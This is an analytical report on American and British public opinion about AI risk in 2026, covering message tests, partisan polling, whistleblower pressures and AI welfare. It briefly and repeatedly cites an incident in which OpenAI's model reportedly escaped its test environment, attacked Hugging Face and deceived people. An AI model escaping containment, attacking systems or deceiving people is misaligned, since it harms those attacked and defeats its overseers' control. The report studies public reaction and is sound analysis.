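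In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's model escaped its test environment, attacked Hugging Face and deceived people. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to them, whereas in July it had sounded like fearmongering. The script that worked began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered the Hugging Face attack and future dangers, and ended with specific laws. Conservatives accepted those laws grudgingly, but preferred them to "more regulation" in general.

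An incident may well persuade conservatives better than an expert does, but Engagious also changed other things between the rounds. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted in the script that the danger sounded like science fiction. No group in August heard the old script for comparison, so the Hugging Face story cannot be credited with all of the improvement. The result is also discouraging for anyone with a new risk to report, because the most persuasive part of the script was something that had already happened.

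Other tests suggest that direct talk of catastrophe can change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard after which the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Those who knew least about the subject moved most. But people who go to a talk on AI extinction are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% shows, and there was no comparison group. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article on superintelligence, after which 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe and 56% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. They could probably guess the article's purpose, which may have affected their answers.

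### Lessons from climate protest

Leicht's fear that radicals discredit moderates has been tested more in climate politics. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial in which 2,573 people each read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive protests, while 649 people read none. Readers became more likely to mention the environment as an important issue, and the effects on opinion were mainly positive. This counts against the idea that disruption always backfires, but it does not show whether readers thought less of moderate environmental groups, which is what Leicht predicts for AI.

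Climate campaigners have also tested polite wording. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don’t ask*, worked with Extinction Rebellion on a trial that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some advertisements for local events urged people to act, and others politely invited them. The researchers advise telling people to act rather than asking them. But a firm invitation to a meeting is only mildly blunt, so advocates can learn little from the trial about whether to call a company's staff reckless.

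Almost all these studies record how people react soon after reading or hearing a message. In public debate, people hear a warning many times over months, often along with attacks on whoever gave it, and they learn what their friends and party leaders think of it. Opinions that change within minutes may change back just as fast. Engagious did test a script against regulation, which participants found weak, but no trusted politician endorsed the script. The last of the Engagious groups met 25 days before Trump told his supporters that the danger was a hoax.

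## How far the public has divided

Opinion polls can help show whether Trump's supporters adopted the view of AI's dangers that he urged on them in his posts of 14 September 2026. Democrats and Republicans now differ considerably over how serious those dangers are, but the gap seems to have opened before the posts, and it grew mainly because people on the left became more worried. Most people in both parties still want safety to come first, though they divide far more sharply when a question mentions Trump.

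### Two parties passing each other

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 5,023 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.

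Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% to 50%, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. The national figure changed little, from 52% to 50%, so it did not show either shift. It was back at 52% in June 2026, when Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults, but its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) compares age groups, not parties.

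Two studies from October 2025 also found little division. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a survey of 2,519 adults, concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, except where trust in scientists was involved. The website Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 worries and found that their politics had no significant effect on their overall level of concern.

None of this shows that the parties feared the same things. Someone who is more concerned than excited about AI in daily life may be worried about a child's homework and may never have thought about human extinction.

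### Liberals and the end of the human race

On 3 April 2023, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

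Concern was at first 3 points lower among liberals than among conservatives, and later 17 points higher. Nearly all of that 20-point change came from liberals, whose concern rose by 19 points. Conservatives' concern fell by one point, which could easily be chance.

Conservatives did not become less afraid, but Republican leaders may still have influenced them. AI models became far more capable between the two readings, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If news like that worries most people who hear it, conservative concern should have risen too, and speeches like Vance's in Paris may have held it down. Alternatively, liberals may have grown more afraid because they came to associate AI with an administration they dislike. Two readings three years apart are too few to show which explanation is right, or whether both are.

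The timing makes it unlikely that Trump's posts created the gap. YouGov had published the new figures by 15 September, the day after the posts. If the interviews took several days, most took place before he posted, but YouGov can finish a poll within a day, as it did in April 2023. An earlier YouGov survey of 2,177 adult citizens is better evidence. It ran from 18 February to 1 March 2026, six months before Trump called the danger a hoax, and found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, a gap of nine points. However, the question did not single out AI, and the results were split by party, while those in the other series were split by ideology.

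Changes in poll results over time mean little unless the wording stays the same, because small differences in wording produce very different levels of fear. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It is easier to agree with a statement of concern than with a prediction. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since one person may mean that extinction is likely and another that it would be terrible however unlikely it is. A liberal and a conservative could therefore give different answers while agreeing about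 the odds.

### Dangers, priorities and the president

Three pollsters compared the parties in the two weeks after Trump's posts. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, within two days of the posts. A YouGov poll for *The Economist* asked Americans from 18 to 21 September how serious the risks of AI were (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September whether AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

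The published results of *Trump and AI* name neither a pollster nor a client. Their layout and description of the sample closely match those of AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey for an advocacy group. Both surveys had exactly 1,007 respondents. But the same template appears in Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) and in Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,257 likely voters for a progressive campaign group. One polling firm probably worked for all of them, so the template does not identify the client. The three known clients all want stricter rules for AI, which is a reason to compare the September results with those of a pollster that has no such interest. Fox News asked a similar question in May, as reported in Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

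The table gives answers by party, with the smallest gap first.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | Balara, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Distrust AI companies to give safety enough priority | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 78% | 58% | 20 |
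| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | 86% | 18% | 68 |

The seven-point gap over safety may be due to chance. If Democrats and Republicans each made up about a third of the 1,007 voters, sampling error could produce a difference of about eight points. Fox News found a similarly small gap four months earlier, so the result does not seem to depend on who paid for the poll or on what Trump wrote in between.

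The gaps of more than 20 points over the speed of AI development and the seriousness of its risks are too large to be chance. Republicans following Trump would produce such gaps, but a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives had probably opened before he wrote anything on the subject. Independents were also closer to Democrats than to Republicans on the seriousness of the risks, which 45% of them called very serious. Republicans who did not call the risks "very serious" may still have thought them somewhat serious, which is very different from thinking them a hoax.

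In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% were not sure. Forty-two percent thought he put innovation first, and 28% thought he put safety first. Since 73% put safety first themselves, quite a few must not have shared the priority they thought he had. They had at most two days to take in the posts before the poll, so they may not have made up their minds.

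On data centres, Republicans disagreed with Trump more openly. On the day of the posts, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that Republicans in a poll of 1,000 people opposed a data centre in their own community by 52% to 18%. Even among the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 42% were opposed and 25% in favour. A data centre raises electricity bills and uses up local land, which gives people reasons to oppose it that don't depend on their party's position, whereas they have no comparable experience of a rogue AI.

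### When the question mentions China

Agreement on safety weakens when people have to weigh safety against competition with China, which was the administration's main argument for moving fast. In September, 63% of respondents to a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

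By contrast, Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Both questions mention a drawback, but many people would hardly notice a slower product launch, whereas Republicans in particular have heard a great deal about losing to a rival country. AP-NORC found the same pattern when it asked about the government's priorities. Similar shares of both parties thought it important to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation, but the parties differed over competition with other countries and harm to the environment.

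Trump's voters are divided over whether AI safety should come before beating China. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reported in May that 54% of Trump voters who do not identify with MAGA put safety first, while MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%. Dean Ball, who led the writing of Trump's AI Action Plan and has since left the White House, told Politico that Republican voters were "by and large" not convinced that no regulation was best.

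These results complicate the idea that Trump's supporters simply take cues from him. A voter who wants to keep ahead of China may have picked up that priority from Trump, but it is also an argument with some substance that other people can answer. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax would not need to make that argument.

### October and November

Republicans' views of AI became more favourable between September and early October, according to *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) by Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives. In September, 47% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI and 48% an unfavourable one. In the 1–5 October survey, 54% had a favourable view and 39% an unfavourable one, so net favourability rose from minus 1 to plus 15.

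Trump's attack on the warnings could have caused this, and so could the accord he signed with AI companies on 29 September, which may have reassured people. But the change was not confined to his party. The balance rose by 10 points among all Americans and by 22 among men aged 55 and over. Republicans had also been at plus 17 in December 2025, so their views may have recovered after a few weeks of frightening news. Someone can also like AI and use a chatbot every day, yet still think its successors might be dangerous.

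The posts don't appear to have won Trump support. In July, Puck (2026) had found that 30% of voters approved of his handling of AI and 47% disapproved. Navigator's figures in October were 33% and 52%. In November, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 26% of registered voters approved and 56% disapproved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pollsters use different samples and wording, so these figures don't establish a trend. They also don't show whether the gap over AI's dangers lasted, because a voter can disapprove of Trump's handling of AI without fearing AI.

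Trump's allies spent part of September trying to make Dario Amodei the face of "doomerism", but the campaign had reached few people by early October. Navigator found that 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with him, and 65% with Sam Altman. Most voters therefore could not have discounted a warning because it came from Amodei. They would be more likely to hear of it from a politician or news channel they already trusted or distrusted.

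### Agreeing on a policy and not on who runs it

Voters in both parties have wanted more AI regulation for some time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 65% of them, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. AI Policy Institute (2026) tested several wordings in June and found that a majority of likely voters preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either a ban or no rules at all. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters said that neither Trump's administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

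People who want AI regulated may not trust a particular government to do it. In a March 2025 Pew survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats presumably trusted the European Union more than their own government because Trump was in charge of the latter. In the YouGov survey of early 2026, 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the American government to use technology responsibly.

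People who truthfully tell pollsters that safety comes first could still ask their senators to vote against the mid-September Senate draft, which would let the federal government block unsafe models. A Democrat might want the government to have that power but not want Trump's appointees to decide which models are unsafe. A Republican might accept it under Trump but dread what the next Democratic president would do with it.

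Voters might also mean different things by "safety", a word that still suggests censorship to some conservatives. *Trump and AI* asked people which of two options they prioritised "most when it comes to AI", but not what they would give up for it. Even voters who agree on the word might not accept a warning about an unfamiliar danger.

Neither party has yet convinced voters that it would handle AI better, and the polls contradict each other partly because they offer different choices. In April, Fox News found that 51% of registered voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46% the Republicans, leaving almost nobody undecided. When AP-NORC let people answer "neither", 39% did, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a *New York Times*/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small edge. A week later,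 Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. Navigator found that 44% trusted neither side on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy.

People also care about the subject less than their answers suggest. In Quinnipiac's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. But only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues in the poll Jain reported, which was conducted before the summer's hacking incidents. A quarter of voters in that poll thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not name it among their top two issues. A legislator could reasonably conclude that they would lose very few votes by ignoring such voters.

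### Britain

British opinion also divides more over the technology than over regulating it. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), part of the British Social Attitudes series, reports how beneficial and how worrying people found eight uses of AI. The researchers subtracted concern from benefit to score each use from minus 3 to plus 3, then compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third. The largest gap was over using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare, which scored minus 0.6 on the left and plus 0.2 on the right. Driverless cars scored minus 0.7 with both groups. For most uses, the two groups saw similar benefits, but the left worried more.

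Support for regulation was equally high on the left and the right. Sippy and colleagues contrast this with earlier American studies, in which conservatives tended to see AI as risky but opposed government oversight. American Republicans in September 2026 no longer fitted that description, since they were less worried than Democrats but most still put safety first.

Other British surveys also find strong support for regulation. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. Respondents chose safety over economic opportunity by wide margins on questions such as child safety and independent oversight, but were almost evenly split on sharing health service data. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry during the September 2026 warnings. The British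 Social Attitudes questions were asked more than a year before those warnings and covered everyday uses of AI, so they cannot show whether the British left and right would divide over extinction as Americans have.

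## Whether hostility keeps people from raising concerns

Opinion polls measure what people think of dangers they have already heard about, but someone must first notice a danger and be willing to mention it. A hostile climate could have a chilling effect, meaning that people stay silent because they fear social, professional or legal consequences. It could also leave them with no official body to tell. Silence is hard to study because a warning that nobody gave leaves no record. Nearly all the documented cases involve people who spoke anyway, so they show what can happen to people who raise concerns but give little indication of how many others kept quiet.

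### Fear of isolation

In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a theory called the spiral of silence. In her theory, people watch which opinions are gaining ground around them, and most are afraid of being shunned, so those who feel outnumbered say less. Their silence makes their opinion seem rarer than it is, and more of the people who hold it fall quiet. An opinion can almost disappear from public view this way without anyone changing their mind.

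Studies have found that people are less willing to voice an opinion when they think few others share it, but on average the effect is small. Researchers usually measure it as a correlation between perceived support and willingness to speak, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A 1997 analysis of 17 studies found a correlation of about 0.05. In *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018), Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found 0.10. That is roughly what one would see if 55% of people who felt supported spoke up, compared with 45% of those who felt outnumbered. The effect was no weaker online. It rose to 0.34, or about 67% compared with 33%, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues they experience directly.

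An AI researcher who doubts her team's precautions has to tell people she sees every day, and her doubts concern work she does herself. The larger figure may therefore apply better to AI laboratories, though colleagues, unlike neighbours, can also delay a promotion.

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) studied Reddit users in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*. Of the participants who thought their opinion was in the minority, 72.1% stayed silent, and they were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. The comparison between the two groups is more informative than the 72.1% figure, because many people read Reddit without ever posting. People silenced themselves less in communities they saw as diverse.

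By this theory, Americans who fear extinction should feel fairly free to say so, since most people in Politico's September poll shared the fear. But people probably compare themselves with those around them more than with a national poll. An engineer on a team rushing to release a model could share the majority's fear and still feel alone with it.

### Jobs, shares and confidentiality

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry. After journalists published the terms, Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares and would release former staff from the promise. Even if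 OpenAI never took back shares, the threat of losing them may have stopped people from criticising the company.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also wanted anonymous ways to reach company boards and regulators. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* quotes their argument that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that concerned them "are not yet regulated". This gap matters most for emerging risks, because legislators have rarely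 had time to regulate them.

Employees who raise concerns now have some protection. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, and the company opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024. However, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In 2025, California's SB 53 became the first state law to protect AI whistleblowers. Elsewhere in the United States, employees must rely on "patchy state laws" or present their concern as a matter for the financial regulator, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*.

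The complaints continued in autumn 2026. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported that three dismissed workers believed OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may need to show somebody a confidential document to prove that a danger is real. A month later, Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, described growing frustration at Google DeepMind in London over legally binding limits on what staff may say. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covered the same dispute.

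These cases may have little to do with the public quarrel over AI. Companies in many industries make their staff sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's exit terms were in place before Republicans came to distrust the word "safety". Workers were also uneasy before then. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), published in March 2024, reported that a study for the American government had found significant concern among them. A researcher who keeps quiet to protect her shares would probably do so in a calm political climate too. Hostility could make it easier for an employer to dismiss her as a "doomer" or a political operative, but none of the published cases shows this happening.

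AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases from AI and other technology companies and published 22, of which 16 were anonymous disclosures to journalists within about a year. Of the six named people, three founded organisations, one still works for the company he complained about, and one won two lawsuits against Tesla but cannot find work. According to AIWI, all six led to some change at their companies. This is encouraging, but the cases are unrepresentative because such a collection is unlikely to include warnings that failed completely. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and did not ask the companies for their side.

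### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming an ordinary for-profit company. One went to Encode, a small group that had helped to write SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his door while he and his wife were having dinner, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill. Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project was also subpoenaed, said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

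OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case without fully disclosing who funded it. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, and Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. This reasonably explains the questions about Encode's funding, but it is a less convincing reason to demand messages about a state safety bill or to subpoena the Midas Project, which had not taken part in the lawsuit.

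Both groups kept speaking publicly. Calvin's account of the subpoena reached a large audience, and Johnston published his analysis of the attacks on safety advocates in September 2026. But responding to the subpoenas took time and legal fees, and Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover his organisation. Any silencing more likely occurred among their sources. A former OpenAI employee who learns that the company has asked for the names of everyone who spoke to the Midas Project may decide not to contact it. Nobody has counted such people, and doing so would be hard.

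Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the subpoenas didn't seem great, and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". Nine months later he was still at OpenAI, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures on an employee letter. But a senior person who criticises his employer in front of a large audience may be harder to dismiss than a junior one who does it in a meeting.

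### The word "safety" leaves the building

*Wired* reported in March 2025 that the government had sent a revised agreement to the outside scientists who worked with the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested advanced models. In the new version, the government removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Scientists could still use the old terms elsewhere, but people who depend on a government partner tend to notice which terms it removes.

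In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so somebody worried about those still had an office to call. Somebody with a less familiar worry, or one that sounded like fairness, had lost the most obvious place to take it. (Britain's Labour government had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so the change of vocabulary was not peculiar to Republicans.)

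Climate research offers a precedent. In 2017, Donald Trump's first year in office, the American broadcaster NPR found that 40% fewer National Science Foundation grants had "climate change" in the title or summary. Some of the scientists were still studying the same things under other names. Changing the wording may therefore do little harm to an established field, whose members know what "extreme weather" stands for, but it could do more harm to a new subject that people can find only by its name. Counting the AI grants that mention "safety" before and after March 2025 would show how many researchers avoided the word, though not how many gave up the work.

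### Surveys of scientists

Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover what they worry about and seldom whether they keep those worries to themselves. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, for instance, many respondents worried about misuse but few described a specific case. When researchers asked 524 AI specialists in 2019 what they would do if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 25% said they would speak out in the media or online, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. The question was hypothetical and concerned a well-known controversy, and only 17% of those invited responded.

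*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) gives a more direct figure, reporting that 82% of AI workers stay quiet about safety concerns in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. The result fits the theory that people are most cautious with those they know. But workplaces can be intimidating even when national politics is calm, and someone who says nothing in a meeting may still raise the concern privately with a manager afterwards. AIWI, in collaboration with Coventry University, has been running its own anonymous survey of staff at six leading AI companies about what stops them from speaking up.

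Other sciences have better data on harassment. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and found that 15% had received death threats and 22% threats of physical or sexual violence. The journal *Science* wrote to 9,585 researchers who had published on the disease, and 38% of the 510 who replied reported at least one kind of attack. In 2023 the campaign group Global Witness found that 39% of 468 climate scientists had suffered online abuse, including 73% of those who appeared in the media at least once a month.

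People who have been harassed have more reason to answer a survey about harassment. If none of the researchers who didn't answer *Science*'s survey had been attacked, the rate among all 9,585 would be about 2% instead of 38%. The true rate is probably somewhere between the two. *Nature*'s sample is also biased in the other direction, because it left out people who already avoided journalists for fear of abuse.

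Harassment does not always lead to silence, either. The scientists in *Nature*'s survey who were attacked most often were also the most likely to say that it had affected their willingness to give interviews, but most of those surveyed had evidently not stopped giving them. Times Higher Education describes a survey of political scientists in which 43% felt less free to discuss Israel and Palestine than before Trump was president, and 4% felt freer. As reasons for censoring themselves, 64% cited harassment and 48% cited professional consequences such as losing a job or promotion. AI researchers might well cite professional consequences more often than harassment, since many of them work for the companies they would have to criticise.

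### More than a thousand signatures

Hostility did not silence the AI industry's own staff in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing it down. A week later, more than 1,300 employees had signed, according to Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026), in which the New Jersey Democrat backed the letter.

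Signing the letter took less courage than one might infer from the number of signatories. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) called the language careful and slightly vague, and quoted a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories and found that "they don't want a pause".

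The names that akrolsmir copied on the first day roughly indicate how safe people felt. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had endorsed the letter, employed 863 of the 1,134 signatories (76%), while Google employed 191 and Meta 62. Staff may have felt freer to sign where their employer approved, though people who worry about AI may also prefer to work at Anthropic. 267 signatories (24%) remained anonymous, even though chief executives had signed the letter. They may have feared colleagues, strangers on the internet or the government, or simply valued their privacy.

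Other employees took more of a risk. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes how, in early 2026, hundreds of them urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government was already pressuring Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take its place, so these employees were opposing the government and perhaps their employers too.

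Warnings continued after Trump called the danger a hoax in September. In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, published an essay criticising the company he had just left. KPRC AM 950's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that he wanted precautions closer to those of the nuclear industry. The three dismissed OpenAI workers spoke to NPR the same week. In late November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios they feared new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused managers of putting the race first, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. These cases suggest, more strongly than the July letter does, that ridicule from the top of government did not stop people from talking.

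Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that the importance people gave to AI rose more in one week of September than in the whole of the previous year. He calls what followed Jacob Coxon's resignation a "preference cascade", in which people suddenly reveal opinions they had been hiding once they see others do so. If he is right, September is evidence for both sides, because people had been holding back, but the attacks did not keep them quiet once others spoke up.

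### Familiar dangers and strange ones

By 2026, someone who feared extinction from AI could point to Nobel laureates, a one-sentence statement with famous signatures and several well-funded organisations, but someone who discovers a new risk has no such support. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. The employees who opposed the Pentagon had the same aim. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quoted them as writing that the strategy of dividing them "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

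When only a few people have thought about a danger, they do not know who else agrees with them, and a letter cannot show them that many others do. According to the spiral of silence theory, people who feel outnumbered tend to keep quiet. So there is good reason to expect hostility to silence strange new warnings more than familiar ones, but this remains a prediction.

The possible suffering of AI systems is a useful test case. Some philosophers and AI researchers think future systems, or conceivably present ones, could have experiences that matter morally. If they are right, companies that run millions of copies might cause suffering on an enormous scale. The idea is easy to mock. A Talking Points Memo article about public fear of extinction makes a joke of it in the headline, *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*

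Travis M.'s *Study Report* gives the detailed results of Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey, in which 403 Americans rated their concern about each of the 16 worries from 0 to 4. AI suffering came last by a clear margin and was the only worry to average below 2 ("somewhat concerned"). About half the participants read a longer description of each worry with examples, but this raised average concern across the 16 by only 0.14 points, which could be due to chance.

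Fear of ridicule is an unlikely explanation for that result, because the participants answered online and no friend or colleague would see what they chose. Travis M. suggests instead that people may think AI suffering is improbable or even impossible, or that an AI that did suffer would not deserve moral consideration. He adds that no prominent people were urging the public to take the subject seriously. That slightly overstates the neglect, since Anthropic had started a research programme on the welfare of its models six months earlier. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, openly discouraged the study of AI welfare, calling it "both premature, and frankly dangerous", partly because he thought it would encourage people's delusions about chatbots.

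Disbelief in AI suffering may not last. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024, 2034 and 2100. The median answers were 1%, 25% and 70%. Having experiences is not the same as suffering, but a researcher who gives such answers can hardly think the subject absurd. If few of these researchers discuss it in public, they may fear looking foolish, or they may have other work to do and think 2034 is a long way off.

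A subject that ranks low can also still get public attention. In the Clearer Thinking study, superintelligence came only thirteenth of the 16, and eleven months later it was on prime-time television. It had well-known advocates, who could point to a shocking incident. AI suffering so far has neither such advocates nor such an incident. An incident may also be harder to find, because people can't see an AI's pain the way they can see that it has broken into a company's computers.

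### Telling fear from disbelief

Many studies have measured the psychological effect of feeling outnumbered, and others have measured the harassment of scientists in other fields, though less reliably. The evidence on AI consists of individual stories and of figures on silence at work that do not separate the effect of public hostility from the ordinary influence of an employer. A better study would compare what researchers privately believe with what they say in public, and test whether hostility widens the gap.

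A list experiment is one way to get honest answers. Researchers randomly divide AI staff into two groups and give one of them four harmless statements, such as "I have changed employer in the past two years". The other group gets the same four plus one more, "I have kept quiet about a possible danger from AI because of how people might react". Participants report only how many statements are true of them, so nobody can tell what any individual has admitted. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% have kept quiet. The method needs many participants, because even with 500 in each group the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points.

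A second experiment could test whether ridicule discourages people more from raising unfamiliar risks than familiar ones. Participants would read evidence for either a familiar risk, such as an AI that hacks its way out of a test, or an unfamiliar one, such as an AI that might be suffering. Half of each group would also see politicians and colleagues ridiculing somebody who had raised a similar concern. Everyone would then decide whether to sign a short public comment about the risk they had read about. If ridicule cut the share who signed from 60% to 55% for hacking and from 40% to 20% for suffering, that would show that hostility discourages people more from raising the unfamiliar risk. If only 20% signed the comment about suffering with or without the ridicule, disbelief would explain their reluctance better than hostility.

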